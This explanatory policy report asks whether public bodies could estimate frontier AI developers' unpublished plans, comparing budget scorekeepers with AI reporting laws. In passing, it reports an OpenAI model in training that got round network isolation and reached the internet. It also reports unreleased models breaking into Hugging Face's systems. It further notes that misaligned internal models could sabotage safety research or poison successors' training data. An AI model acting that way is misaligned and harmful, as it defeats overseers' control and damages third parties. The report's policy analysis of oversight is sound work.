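# Can Public Bodies Estimate AI Developers' Unpublished Plans?

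## What developers keep unpublished, and why outsiders want to know

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They decide in private which model to train next, how much computing power to buy, what their own staff may do with a new model and when customers can have it. Each of these decisions is an unpublished plan until the company announces it. Governments have reason to want earlier notice, because a model can do harm, and can help build its successor, well before anyone outside the company has used it. It is much less clear how much a public body (an institution set up by law or government) could work out about a plan before the company announces it.

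Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, planned to begin training its next model in November 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a technology blog, reports that the company's share prospectus of 26 October listed among its risk factors a decision to delay the training of a new base model "for more than a month". Five weeks later the chief executive published an essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which explained that the start had moved from November to January. The delay was mainly to give the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how far the model's behaviour fits what people intend. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A public body that read these documents as they appeared would have heard of the run a few days before the month in which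 it was due to begin, and would have learned which month that was only when it was almost over. The passage does not give the run's size or cost.

### Compute, training and inference

Compute means the work that computers do on a model and, loosely, the hardware that does it. The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second. A recent AI chip manages about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a one followed by fifteen zeros). Lawmakers have used 10²⁶ FLOP of training as a threshold for frontier models. A developer with 100,000 such chips would reach that threshold in about twelve days if every chip ran at full speed. In practice chips run well below full speed, and at 40 per cent of it the same run would take about 29 days.

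OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, outlines how a developer makes a model. The developer builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a very large body of data, and then applies other techniques to draw out the model's latent abilities. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions. The parameters, which engineers call weights, are the numbers that determine what the model does. Anyone who copies them has, for most purposes, copied the model. One of the later techniques is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program rewards successful attempts. A training run is this whole process or one large stage of it, and it lasts for weeks or months.

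Inference is the running of a trained model, whether by customers or by the developer's own staff. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a developer produces answers all day for many users and for agents, which are models that work through long tasks with software tools. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that extra compute during inference can raise a model's effective capability far beyond what its training compute would suggest. A public body that counted only training FLOP would miss this increase in capability.

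### Four kinds of plan

The plan to buy compute comes earliest, since the chips and the building must exist before a training run can start. More outsiders know about this plan than any other, because chip suppliers, cloud companies, construction firms, electricity utilities and lenders must all make commitments, often a year or more ahead. The developer faces penalties if it backs out of a contract, so the purchase is fairly firm. But it is a poor guide to what happens next, because the same chips can train one very large model, train several smaller ones, or serve customers.

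Far fewer people know of a planned training run. They are the research leadership, the engineers who prepare it and perhaps the cloud company that hosts the chips. They may know months ahead, but the date can change. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, adds that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with progress on safety by January. A run can also stop after it has begun. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on a company statement, a model in training at OpenAI got round the company's network isolation and reached the internet on 20 September, and OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

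Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run start. The blogger accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The claim that Anthropic is the only source seems right about the dates but a little strong about the run, since a company that hosts the chips would presumably notice when they became busy. That company has no duty to tell the public, though, and busy chips may be doing some other job.

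Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, rarely has a clear start date. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how a model can pass gradually from an experiment to something staff rely on, with no moment that anyone would call deployment. The people who know about this use are the employees themselves, and they know it more as a practice than as a plan. Anthropic, however, will now wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model in research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt, as Tech Trenches notes, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as such work. Even if the company follows the rule strictly, a public body that first heard of a model on the day its training ended would have two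 weeks before the company could use it in research on its successors.

Kwon and Casper restrict the term "internal deployment" to systems available only within the developing organisation. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does privileged tasks inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can buy the same model. The wider definition suits an estimator better because a model still speeds up a developer's research after it goes on sale.

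More people know about a coming release than about a developer's other unpublished plans. They include outside testers and early customers, and they hear of it weeks or sometimes months ahead. The plan can still change at that stage. In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, because it was not good enough at staying within the scope of its instructions. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. Amodei said on X, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June.

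### Why release is a late point for oversight

Developers usually use a model internally for some time before releasing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as successive stages, each with its own safeguards. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that Mythos was widely used internally during the later stages of its own development. A rule that applies only from release therefore does not cover a period in which the model is already doing consequential work under different conditions.

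Kwon and Casper find three differences between internal and external deployment, one of which is how the system is configured. Customers get a model trained to refuse harmful requests, with filters and usage limits. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and they may let the model read the company's private code, write experimental code or launch training runs.

Access also differs. A customer reaches the model through a metered and logged interface with narrow permissions, whereas an employee may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to new tools. Inside the company, one model can also call on others, with little human attention to what passes between them. Finally, the applications differ. Products serve outside customers, while the internal uses that Kwon and Casper have in mind include business strategy, AI research itself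 and the analysis of detailed user data.

Much of their evidence for this picture comes from what companies and their executives have chosen to say publicly, so it is better evidence of what is possible than of how common it is. A later statement from OpenAI fits the picture. IT之家 reports that once a model enters internal deployment, employees can give it access to the wider internet, the office messaging system, code and the company's infrastructure, and that OpenAI accepts that the risk rises at that point. The company says it relies more heavily on alignment and live monitoring to compensate. Outsiders cannot easily check how well that works.

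When a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and rivals analyse it, so a regulator can learn about it without asking the developer. Kwon and Casper observe that if a company uses a model only internally, outsiders learn only what the company discloses. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where the US regulator has inspectors on site, and with medicines, whose makers must submit trial protocols before they test on people.

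Even outsiders who think that released models are safe have reason to care about internal use. If a developer's best model helps to design the next one, decisions about its internal use determine how fast the public products improve and in what direction. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model in such a role could distort safety research, put exploitable flaws into code or poison the training data of its successors. Internal models can also harm outsiders directly. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei, writing from the developer's side, argues that the size of the risk depends on choices such as how carefully a company trains a model and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong, and companies make those choices before release.

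Some models may never be released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources who describe a debate, inside and outside both companies, about reserving future frontier models for internal use. The sources are anonymous, and some clearly want their employers to slow down, so their account of how powerful the unreleased models are deserves some caution. Their claim that the debate is happening is easier to believe. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", yet a rule triggered by release would not cover the companies' strongest systems if they were kept internal.

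### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep plans to themselves. Their methods for building and evaluating models are trade secrets that cost a lot to develop, and Kwon and Casper accept that information given to a government can leak or come out through transparency laws. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a rival that learned of a new run well before release could adjust its own plans in time. Charnock and colleagues also worry about a race, because developers who learned that a competitor had shifted much of its compute to internal research might feel pushed to do the same.

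Dates may also affect share prices now that Anthropic is a listed company. WPXI reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the essay. An official who knew such a date in advance might well have inside information.

Theft is another concern, because a model in internal use may be worth more than anything its developer has released, and foreign states have strong reasons to want it. Kwon and Casper list the protections it would need, including development systems with no internet connection and close monitoring of insiders, and they note that all of these are expensive and slow. A government office that kept a file on every developer's plans would be one more place to attack. The file would be much less valuable than the weights, since nobody can run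 a model from a date and a FLOP estimate, but a thief could use it to work out where and when to look.

The last reason is that plans change. An estimate made in September of a November run at Anthropic would have been out of date before November. A published figure of that sort could mislead investors and other governments, and might make a developer reluctant to change its plan when it should.

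These are stronger arguments against publication than against telling a public body in confidence. Charnock and colleagues think that developers could give regulators the sensitive details and the public a summary, or publish after a short delay. Because plans change, estimates of them should be dated and revised. Developers' views of what must stay secret can change too. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* observes that pretraining figures are normally closely guarded, but in November OpenAI published its own. They measure how well each of its models since GPT-3.5 predicts the next token in a sample of the company's code. OpenAI conceded that this would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the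 company for accepting a real disadvantage. However, OpenAI decided what to show and when, and a public body cannot plan its work around voluntary disclosures of that kind.

### Who might make the estimates

Five public bodies are the obvious candidates.

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Department of Commerce, tests models by agreement with their developers.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's technology department, tests models and their safeguards, also by agreement.
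- The EU AI Office, within the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.
- California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.
- An office in New York's Department of Financial Services has the job of registering large frontier developers and receiving similar summaries.

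Public bodies that oversee AI mainly test, supervise and collect reports. Making numerical estimates of someone else's unpublished plan is closer to the work of a budget scorekeeper. A scorekeeper, such as the US Congressional Budget Office or the UK Office for Budget Responsibility, is an independent public body that estimates by agreed rules how a policy would affect the government's budget. It measures the effect against a baseline, the projection of what happens without the policy, and often does so while the policy is still confidential.

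## How budget scorekeepers estimate plans before they are public

A budget scorekeeper usually sees an unpublished plan because the people who made it want an estimate of its effect on the budget. In Washington, a congressional committee asks for one while it is still drafting a bill, and in London, the Treasury needs one before the Chancellor, the finance minister, can present a Budget. The estimators in both cities start with the plan, whereas an outsider estimating an AI developer's next training run would first have to work out what the plan was.

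### From a draft bill to a published estimate

Congress set up CBO in 1974 to have an alternative to the budget figures from the President's own officials. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) describes how the office handles proposals. Committee staff send in a draft, or sometimes only an idea, and ask what it would cost. CBO answers thousands of these requests each year. Until the proposal is public, the office keeps the preliminary estimate and the committee's name confidential. A committee can therefore learn that its first version is too expensive and change it without anyone else finding out.

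The analysts measure the draft against CBO's baseline, which projects federal revenue and spending over ten years, assuming that current law generally stays in place. Some of the rules for building the baseline are in statute, and CBO has worked out others with the House and Senate budget committees. CBO estimates a bill as written, regardless of what its sponsors meant or how they might amend it, and does not try to predict what Congress will do next. This convention makes estimating much easier, because Congress can change its mind as easily as a company can.

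The wording of a bill can still leave a lot open to interpretation. A 2019 bill would have told the Department of Education to study the physical condition of every public school in the country, with few instructions on how to do it. In a primer on the uncertainty of its estimates, CBO (2025) explains that its analysts asked experts what the department would probably do, then assumed it would combine existing data with a survey and inspections at a sample of schools. The cost estimate would have been higher if they had assumed extensive site visits. In another case, the Indian Health Service thought a bill could require it to provide much more care to people in detention, but CBO read it more narrowly and estimated no significant cost.

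Scorekeepers then estimate how people will respond to the bill. If it makes a benefit more generous, more people will claim it, and if it changes farm subsidies, farmers will plant different crops. A conventional CBO estimate includes responses like these but holds the size of the economy fixed. A "dynamic" estimate also includes changes in the size of the economy, and CBO uses one to enforce budget rules only when Congress tells it to. For changes to income, payroll, estate and excise taxes, CBO must by law use figures from the Joint Committee on Taxation, a separate congressional body.

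Scorekeepers often have little evidence about behaviour. In 2012 the Supreme Court made it optional for states to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and CBO had to revise its projections without knowing which states would go ahead. Rather than predict each state's decision, it estimated what share of the affected population would live in states that expanded fully, partly or not at all. It based those shares on the costs and benefits the states faced and on how they had responded to similar options in the past. An estimator who knew the habits of several AI developers but none of their plans could work in much the same way, though errors would average out far less across half a dozen developers than across fifty states.

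Rare events require a different method. A 2023 railway safety bill would have created a fund to reimburse communities for responding to hazardous material spills. CBO used Department of Transportation records to estimate about 80 spills a year at an average of $230,000 each, or about $18 million a year. According to the primer, most spills would probably cost less than the average, and the worst could cost several times more.

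CBO then issues a single figure from around the middle of the range of likely outcomes. The law requires a formal estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and CBO publishes about a thousand a year. It published 263 in the first quarter of 2026 (CBO, 2026). Reviewers at several levels of the office check each estimate. CBO sends it to the bill's sponsor and the committees concerned, and soon afterwards posts it online with an explanation of how the analysts reached it. The estimate is advisory. According to CBO's summary of the process, the budget committees enforce budget rules, and CBO never makes recommendations.

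The committee does not fully control when confidentiality ends. CBO treats a proposal as public once its sponsors have discussed it publicly in some detail or others have discussed it widely. CBO then makes its preliminary information on public legislative text available to anyone who asks. An AI scorekeeper would need a similar rule, since news of a training run or a coming release often gets out before the developer announces it.

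### A small score, worked through

The calculation at the centre of all this is a subtraction:

score = spending under the policy − spending under the baseline.

Suppose a million households each claim a benefit of $1,000 a year, and a bill would raise it to $1,100. The analysts expect the increase to bring in 2 per cent more claimants.

| Case | Households | Payment | Yearly spending | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
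| Baseline | 1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 million | none |
| Higher payment, same claimants | 1,000,000 | $1,100 | $1,100 million | $100 million |
| Higher payment, 2% more claimants | 1,020,000 | $1,100 | $1,122 million | $122 million |

The score is $122 million, of which $22 million goes to households that would not otherwise have claimed.

Suppose the true number of households claiming the benefit could be 20 per cent higher or lower than the estimate. The score then ranges from about $98 million to about $146 million, which is uncomfortably wide but usable. Most of the error in dollars cancels out because the same wrong number enters both sides of the subtraction.

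A score is much less reliable when its two figures come from different sources. An outsider might have a leaked figure for spending under the policy and a separate guess at the baseline, each accurate to within 5 per cent. Spending under the policy would then lie between $1,066 million and $1,178 million, and the baseline between $950 million and $1,050 million. The score, which is the difference between them, could be anything from $16 million to $228 million. CBO guards against this by requiring all its estimates to rest on one consistent set of projections.

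Some policies' scores depend almost entirely on the baseline. A 2024 farm bill would have limited yearly increases in the cost of the official food basket, which determines the maximum food benefit, to the rate of inflation. Current law requires the Department of Agriculture to re-evaluate the basket every five years. The re-evaluation for 2022, together with the normal inflation adjustment, raised its cost by about 23 per cent. CBO expects further increases from the re-evaluations due in 2027 and 2032. The bill's savings are what those increases would have cost, so the same bill would save little if they turned out to be small.

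The effect of an AI developer's plan also depends on what would happen without it. Suppose a company intends to run 100,000 chips for a month to train a new model. The plan adds a month of the chips' work to the company's training compute if they would otherwise stand idle, but adds nothing if the company would otherwise have used them to train a different model. Even then, the plan may well change the risk. CBO uses current law to determine what would happen without a bill, but a company has no equivalent, and its staff may not have settled on an alternative themselves. An AI scorekeeper would have to choose a convention, such as assuming that each developer's compute keeps growing at its recent rate, and the score would depend on that choice.

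### The Treasury's draft measures at the OBR

The OBR works mainly on the government's own measures. The Budget Responsibility Act 2024 requires an independent OBR assessment to accompany any fiscally significant measure the government announces, with some exceptions, according to the OBR's guide to its legal duties. Parliament passed the Act after the Treasury announced large tax cuts in September 2022 without an OBR forecast.

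The Chancellor normally gives at least ten weeks' notice of a Budget, and the OBR and the Treasury agree a timetable. The OBR begins with a baseline forecast that leaves out any new measures. The Treasury then sends the OBR its draft measures. Analysts in the department responsible, most often the tax authority or the Department for Work and Pensions, write a costing for each one. The costing sets out who pays the tax or receives the benefit, what the measure would cost if nobody changed their behaviour, and how much to allow for the changes people will make.

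The OBR's staff and the three members of its Budget Responsibility Committee question the costing's assumptions and send it back, sometimes more than once. A new forecast round then includes the measures so far, because a large package can affect the whole economy and so change the cost of everything else. Late changes are therefore awkward, and the timetable sets a date after which the OBR will not reopen its economic forecast for them. The OBR's *Memorandum of understanding* with the departments covers practical matters, including access to information, the quality of what departments send, and who may see a report before its release.

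At the end, the OBR either endorses a costing as "reasonable and central", meaning it is about as likely to be too high as too low, or publicly disagrees with it. It publishes the result on Budget day and gives each costing an uncertainty rating, from low to very high. The rating depends on how good the data are, how difficult the modelling is and how unpredictable people's behaviour is. Measures against tax avoidance often get high uncertainty ratings, since the people they target will look for a way round them.

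The government writes the first draft of an OBR costing, whereas CBO's analysts write their own. The British arrangement may be easier to copy for AI, because a developer's engineers know far better than any official what a training run will need, and a public body might need only enough expertise to challenge their estimates. But the OBR depends more than CBO on the candour of the people whose plan it is costing.

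### Election promises in Canada

Canada has rules for political parties that want to keep their plans secret from the government. Under the *Parliament of Canada Act* (1985), a party can ask the Parliamentary Budget Officer to estimate the cost of promises it is only considering. The service opens 120 days before a scheduled general election, or when Parliament dissolves if that happens first. The party must describe the proposal in writing, including its details and objectives, and the Officer can ask for more information.

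The Officer often needs data and help from a government department, whose minister belongs to a rival party. Under the Act, a minister who agrees to let the department help must leave the arrangements entirely to the senior official. The Officer must not tell the minister anything about a request, or tell the department which party made it.

If the party withdraws the request before it receives the report, the Officer stops work and can never disclose the request or the estimate. Once the party announces the proposal, it has to notify the Officer, who publishes the report as soon as feasible, but not on or after election day. If the Officer lacks the time or information to finish, the Act requires the Officer to tell the party and, if the proposal is already public, to publish the reasons.

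This procedure seems the most promising of the three for estimating a private company's plans, because the Act is designed for a party and a government that are opponents. However, parties take part by choice. They can request a costing from a neutral official to make a promise more credible to voters, or not ask if they expect an embarrassing figure. If a public body relied on AI developers to volunteer in the same way, it would probably learn the least about the most worrying plans.

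### What the access laws cover

All three scorekeepers have broad rights to information inside government, but their access laws don't give them a right to a private company's records.

The main provision for CBO is section 601(d) of title 2, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code* (2024). It lets the Director obtain information, data, estimates and statistics directly from executive departments, agencies and regulatory commissions, which must supply any available material the Director deems necessary. Until September 2024, agencies could refuse if disclosure would break the law. The Congressional Budget Office Data Sharing Act removed that exception and required CBO to keep the material as confidential as the agency must. CBO employees who leak it face the same penalties as the agency's own staff. A later law can narrow the Director's authority only if it refers specifically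 to the provision.

CBO can therefore get some company information indirectly, by asking a federal agency for figures that a company has given it. As the statute is worded, this would include what CAISI, as part of the Department of Commerce, holds about an unreleased model, if CBO's Director judged it necessary for CBO's work. The statute normally requires CBO to let the public copy data it obtains from agencies, but allows it to withhold trade secrets and commercial information that the government received in confidence, where secrecy is needed to prevent undue harm to a company's competitive position.

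CBO cannot make a company produce a figure that no agency has collected. It faced this problem with a 2019 bill that would have charged royalties on gold, silver, copper and other hardrock minerals from federal land. According to CBO, the government does not collect comprehensive data on how much mining claim holders extract there. The analysts had to combine an Interior Department report on gold production in Nevada, national statistics on mineral production and maps of mine locations. An outsider estimating a developer's compute from chip sales, electricity supplies and data centre locations is in much the same position and can expect a similarly rough answer.

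In Britain, section 9 of the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 gives the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) the equivalent right. The OBR may have access, at any reasonable time, to all "Government information" that it reasonably requires for its main duty. This is information held by a minister or a government department. The OBR can also require help or an explanation from "any person" who holds or is accountable for such information. A company's internal forecasts are not covered until a minister or department has them. Any law that forbids disclosure takes priority over the right. The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 Explanatory Notes* (2011) describe section 9 as a continuation of existing practice.

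The Canadian Officer's right of access is slightly broader in one respect, since it covers parent Crown corporations, which are companies that the state owns, as well as government departments. Section 79.4 of the Parliament of Canada Act entitles the Officer to free and timely access to their information, with exceptions that include certain personal information, legally privileged material and cabinet confidences. Ministers discuss their unannounced plans in cabinet, so the Officer may have no right to information about those plans despite having a strong right to departmental data. A department that refuses a request must justify its refusal in writing, and the Officer can complain to the Speakers of both houses or to a parliamentary committee, but the access provisions contain no fine or other penalty.

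### How far the estimates miss

CBO regularly compares its projections with what happened, and it published its review of fiscal year 2025 in January 2026. The raw figures for that year show how accurate a good baseline can be. In January 2025 CBO projected revenue of $5,163 billion and spending of $7,028 billion. Actual revenue was about $5,235 billion, 1.4 per cent higher, and actual spending was about $7,010 billion, 0.3 per cent lower. The deficit was $1,775 billion, about 5 per cent less than the projected $1,865 billion. As in the worked example, small errors in two large numbers produced a larger percentage error in the difference between them. Some of the accuracy was luck, because the projection assumed the tariffs then in force. Customs revenue more than doubled that year after the administration raised them, so errors in the opposite direction must have offset some of the increase.

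The OBR did much worse for the British financial year 2024–25. In March 2024 it forecast government borrowing of £87 billion, but the government borrowed roughly £150 billion. A new government took office in July 2024 and raised spending in its October Budget, which explains a good part of the gap. A forecast based on existing policy is not supposed to anticipate an election result, so a fair judgment of the OBR's skill would leave such changes out. But a minister who had relied on the £87 billion figure would still have been badly wrong.

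Accuracy also depends on what is being estimated. CBO says in its primer that its projections tend to be better for programmes such as Social Security, which have stable numbers of participants and clear rules, than for the funds that insure bank deposits, where spending follows the financial markets. A developer's plans for compute look more like deposit insurance, because they depend on a few large decisions that are shaped by what investors will pay for and what rivals do.

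Scores are harder to check than projections. After a law changes an existing programme, CBO can observe what the programme costs, but it can only estimate what it would have cost without the law. CBO says it looks back at its cost estimates when the necessary data are available, but even good data don't remove this limit. An AI scorekeeper would have the same problem. It could compare its estimate of a run's compute with the actual total, if the developer disclosed it, but it could never directly observe what the developer would have done otherwise.

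### Missing information and lost secrets

The OBR has also found that a legal right to information does not guarantee receiving it. In October 2024 it published a review of how it had prepared the spending figures in its March 2024 forecast. The Treasury had known at the time of about £9.5 billion of pressures on departments' budgets for the coming year and had not disclosed them. That was about 11 per cent of the borrowing the OBR had forecast. The OBR concluded that it would have made a materially different judgement with that information. Under Section 9, which had been in force for 13 years, it could have demanded the figures if it had known they existed.

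A power to request documents works best for someone who already has a rough idea of what is in them. The OBR had worked with the same Treasury officials twice a year since 2010 and still missed a problem of this size. A new public body would know much less about what to ask an AI developer. The developer would need to be required to disclose important information without being asked, and the body would need some independent figures to help it notice gaps in what it was told.

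Keeping plans secret has also proved difficult. In November 2025 CBO confirmed a security incident, after news reports that a suspected foreign hacker had broken into its network. Congressional offices had to consider that the intruder might have read their correspondence with CBO's analysts, which can include questions about bills that nobody has introduced. On 26 November, about 40 minutes before the Chancellor was due to present the Budget, people found that they could open the OBR's full forecast, including the costings of her measures, by guessing its web address. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned a few days later.

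Of the two failures, CBO's breach is the more worrying precedent for AI, because unpublished bills can stay sensitive for months, as a developer's training plans can. The OBR's mistake was embarrassing, and possibly profitable for some traders, but its effect was brief because the Budget forecast would have been public within the hour anyway. A body that held developers' plans could reduce the damage from a theft by keeping the developer's identity separate from the technical figures wherever the work allowed, as the Canadian Act does with party names. With so few frontier developers, however, the figures alone might often identify the company.

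### How much of the method is open

Critics have long complained that outsiders cannot check CBO's calculations. CBO put only six models on GitHub, a public site for computer code, in its first five years there, according to libertylensecon's blog post *A Good Start*. CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, told a House hearing in November 2025 that scoring that year's large tax and spending bill had slowed publication, and he promised to publish more in 2026.

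*Transparency at CBO* (2026) reports that CBO had published 25 collections of code online by April. They include the models it uses to project the budgetary effects of tariffs, the balances of the Social Security trust funds and the effect of permit rules on private investment, as well as one that estimates the uncertainty of its economic forecasts. Outside economists can use the code to change an assumption and see how much the result changes, which is a better test of a model than reading a description of it.

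The blogger credits CBO for this but points out that the new models are parts of a larger system, and outsiders still cannot trace an estimate from the separate models to a bill's final score. The Joint Committee on Taxation, whose figures CBO must use for most taxes, remains "a black box". The post calls on Congress to pass a bill, first introduced in 2017, that would require CBO to show its work, and to extend that requirement to the Joint Committee.

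The complaint about the missing connections is fair, but more code would settle only some of it. Analysts make several of CBO's most important judgements, such as how many people would live in states that expanded Medicaid, before they run any code. CBO explains many of these judgements in writing, and critics can dispute them without seeing the code. But CBO does not publish its work on a proposal while it is confidential, so the only people outside the office who can challenge the estimate during that time are the committee staff who asked for it.

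## What developers must report about models they have not released

A congressional committee sends CBO its draft bill because it wants a cost estimate. An AI developer has no such reason to send a government its plans, so a public body that wants to see them early needs a reporting duty, which is a legal requirement that developers send information without being asked. Laws passed by late 2026 require a fair amount of information about existing models but very little about planned ones. The American scheme that would have required the most information about plans ended before the Commerce Department finished writing the rules.

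### The American scheme that lapsed

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The companies would have to describe their ongoing and planned training, say who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster would have to report its location and computing power.

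In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to make this reporting routine (Federal Register, 2024). Each company would report every quarter on what it had done that quarter and what it planned to do in the next six months. A company that no longer met the conditions would have to keep reporting until it had filed seven reports with nothing new in them, which would take almost two years. This would have been useful to an estimator, because a missing report would have meant that the company had broken the rule, not that it had nothing new to report.

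The thresholds were high. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a law firm's summary, gives them as 10²⁶ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster whose machines are linked at 300 gigabits per second or faster. A cluster that powerful would need about 100,000 recent AI chips.

Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies to find out whether American industry can support national defence. The rule partly reflects that purpose. According to the Federal Register notice, the government needed to know how many companies were planning such models partly to decide whether to encourage more of them. The Act also kept the reports confidential. The order's list of required information covered training and development but did not mention release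 dates or a company's own use of its models, so two of the four kinds of plan would have gone largely unreported.

Anthropic's postponed training run suggests how well the six-month horizon would have worked. Suppose the rule had been in force in 2026 and the company had decided by the end of June to start the run in November. Its second-quarter report would have included the run, giving Commerce about four months' notice. The third-quarter report, filed in October, would probably have given the same date. If the company then decided on the delay later that month, Commerce might not have learned of it until the next report in January, when the postponed run was due to begin. Commerce can learn from quarterly reports that a plan exists, but the details can go out of date between reports, and nobody is obliged to correct them.

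Commerce never finalized the rule, so nobody found out how it would have worked in practice. The department had sent a compulsory survey in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

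### Europe's early notice

The EU has a narrower forward-looking duty in force. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 52, the provider (the Act's word for the developer) must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of it becoming known that it will.

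The second of these triggers matters more because it can require notice before training starts. A cluster of 100,000 chips running at 40 per cent of full speed would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days, but a duty that began only then would still produce a notice after training had started. Developers reserve their chips well in advance and know roughly how large a run will be. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission therefore expects a provider to estimate the compute before it begins a large pretraining run, and to give notice if the estimate is over the threshold.

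A notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition or will meet it, which in practice means an estimate of its training compute. The Act doesn't require a start date, a cost or a release date. Developers submit one notification for each model, and the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. It is not obvious when a developer "knows" that a model will cross the threshold. A company that tentatively schedules a training run five months ahead could reasonably say that it doesn't know until it has committed the chips. The Commission could then receive the notification weeks before training starts, but it could not rely on receiving it months before.

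The duty may also not cover a model that the developer never intends to sell. Kwon and Casper point out that the Act applies to general-purpose models that a provider places on the market. They think most models in serious internal use would still be covered, because Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The Act's definition of putting into service includes the provider's own use. Their view seems too confident, because the same recital exempts a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could claim the exemption for a model that only assists its researchers, and the Commission could answer that a model which writes much of the next product's code is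 essential to that product. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, the companies with the strongest reason to keep a model internal can argue that they need not report it.

### Forecasts in the Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Most large Western developers signed at least the part on safety and security, although Meta declined that summer. Signatories write two kinds of document for the Commission's AI Office.

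One is a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how the company assesses and limits severe risks across all its models. Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, the company must define tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. It can give the estimate as a range of dates or as probabilities, and must explain its assumptions. The company must send the AI Office the unredacted Framework within five business days of confirming it, and review it at least once a year.

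No other duty in force comes as close to what a scorekeeper would want. If a company estimated in January that it would reach its next tier for cyberattacks between June and December, the AI Office could check the estimate at the end of the year, much as CBO checks its own projections. After a few rounds, it would know which companies' estimates tend to be early or late. But Measure 4.1 lets each company define its own tiers, as Kwon and Casper note. One company's next tier may describe abilities that another company's models already have, so the dates can't simply be compared. The estimates also cover when a capability may arrive but not which training run will produce it.

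The other document is a Model Report, which covers a single model in much more detail. Measure 7.1 requires it to describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Those internal uses are relevant here, but the report is due only when the company places the model on the market.

Afterwards, Measure 7.6 requires an update if the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gains new tools or more compute for inference. The company judges what counts as material. Kwon and Casper worry that many small changes, each immaterial by itself, could add up to a large one without ever triggering an update. They find that, for a model that stays internal, European regulators would mainly see reports of serious incidents and the Framework, a high-level account of the company's processes. The AI Office can also request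 more documents if it knows what to ask for.

### What California and New York receive

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly addresses developers' internal use of their models. It applies in full to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use. Catastrophic risk here roughly means a risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

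The statute requires a summary every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates to the Office in writing. This is slightly looser than the quarterly schedule described by Kwon and Casper and by Charnock and colleagues. An estimator who wants to compare developers at the same date therefore can't rely on them all filing at the same time.

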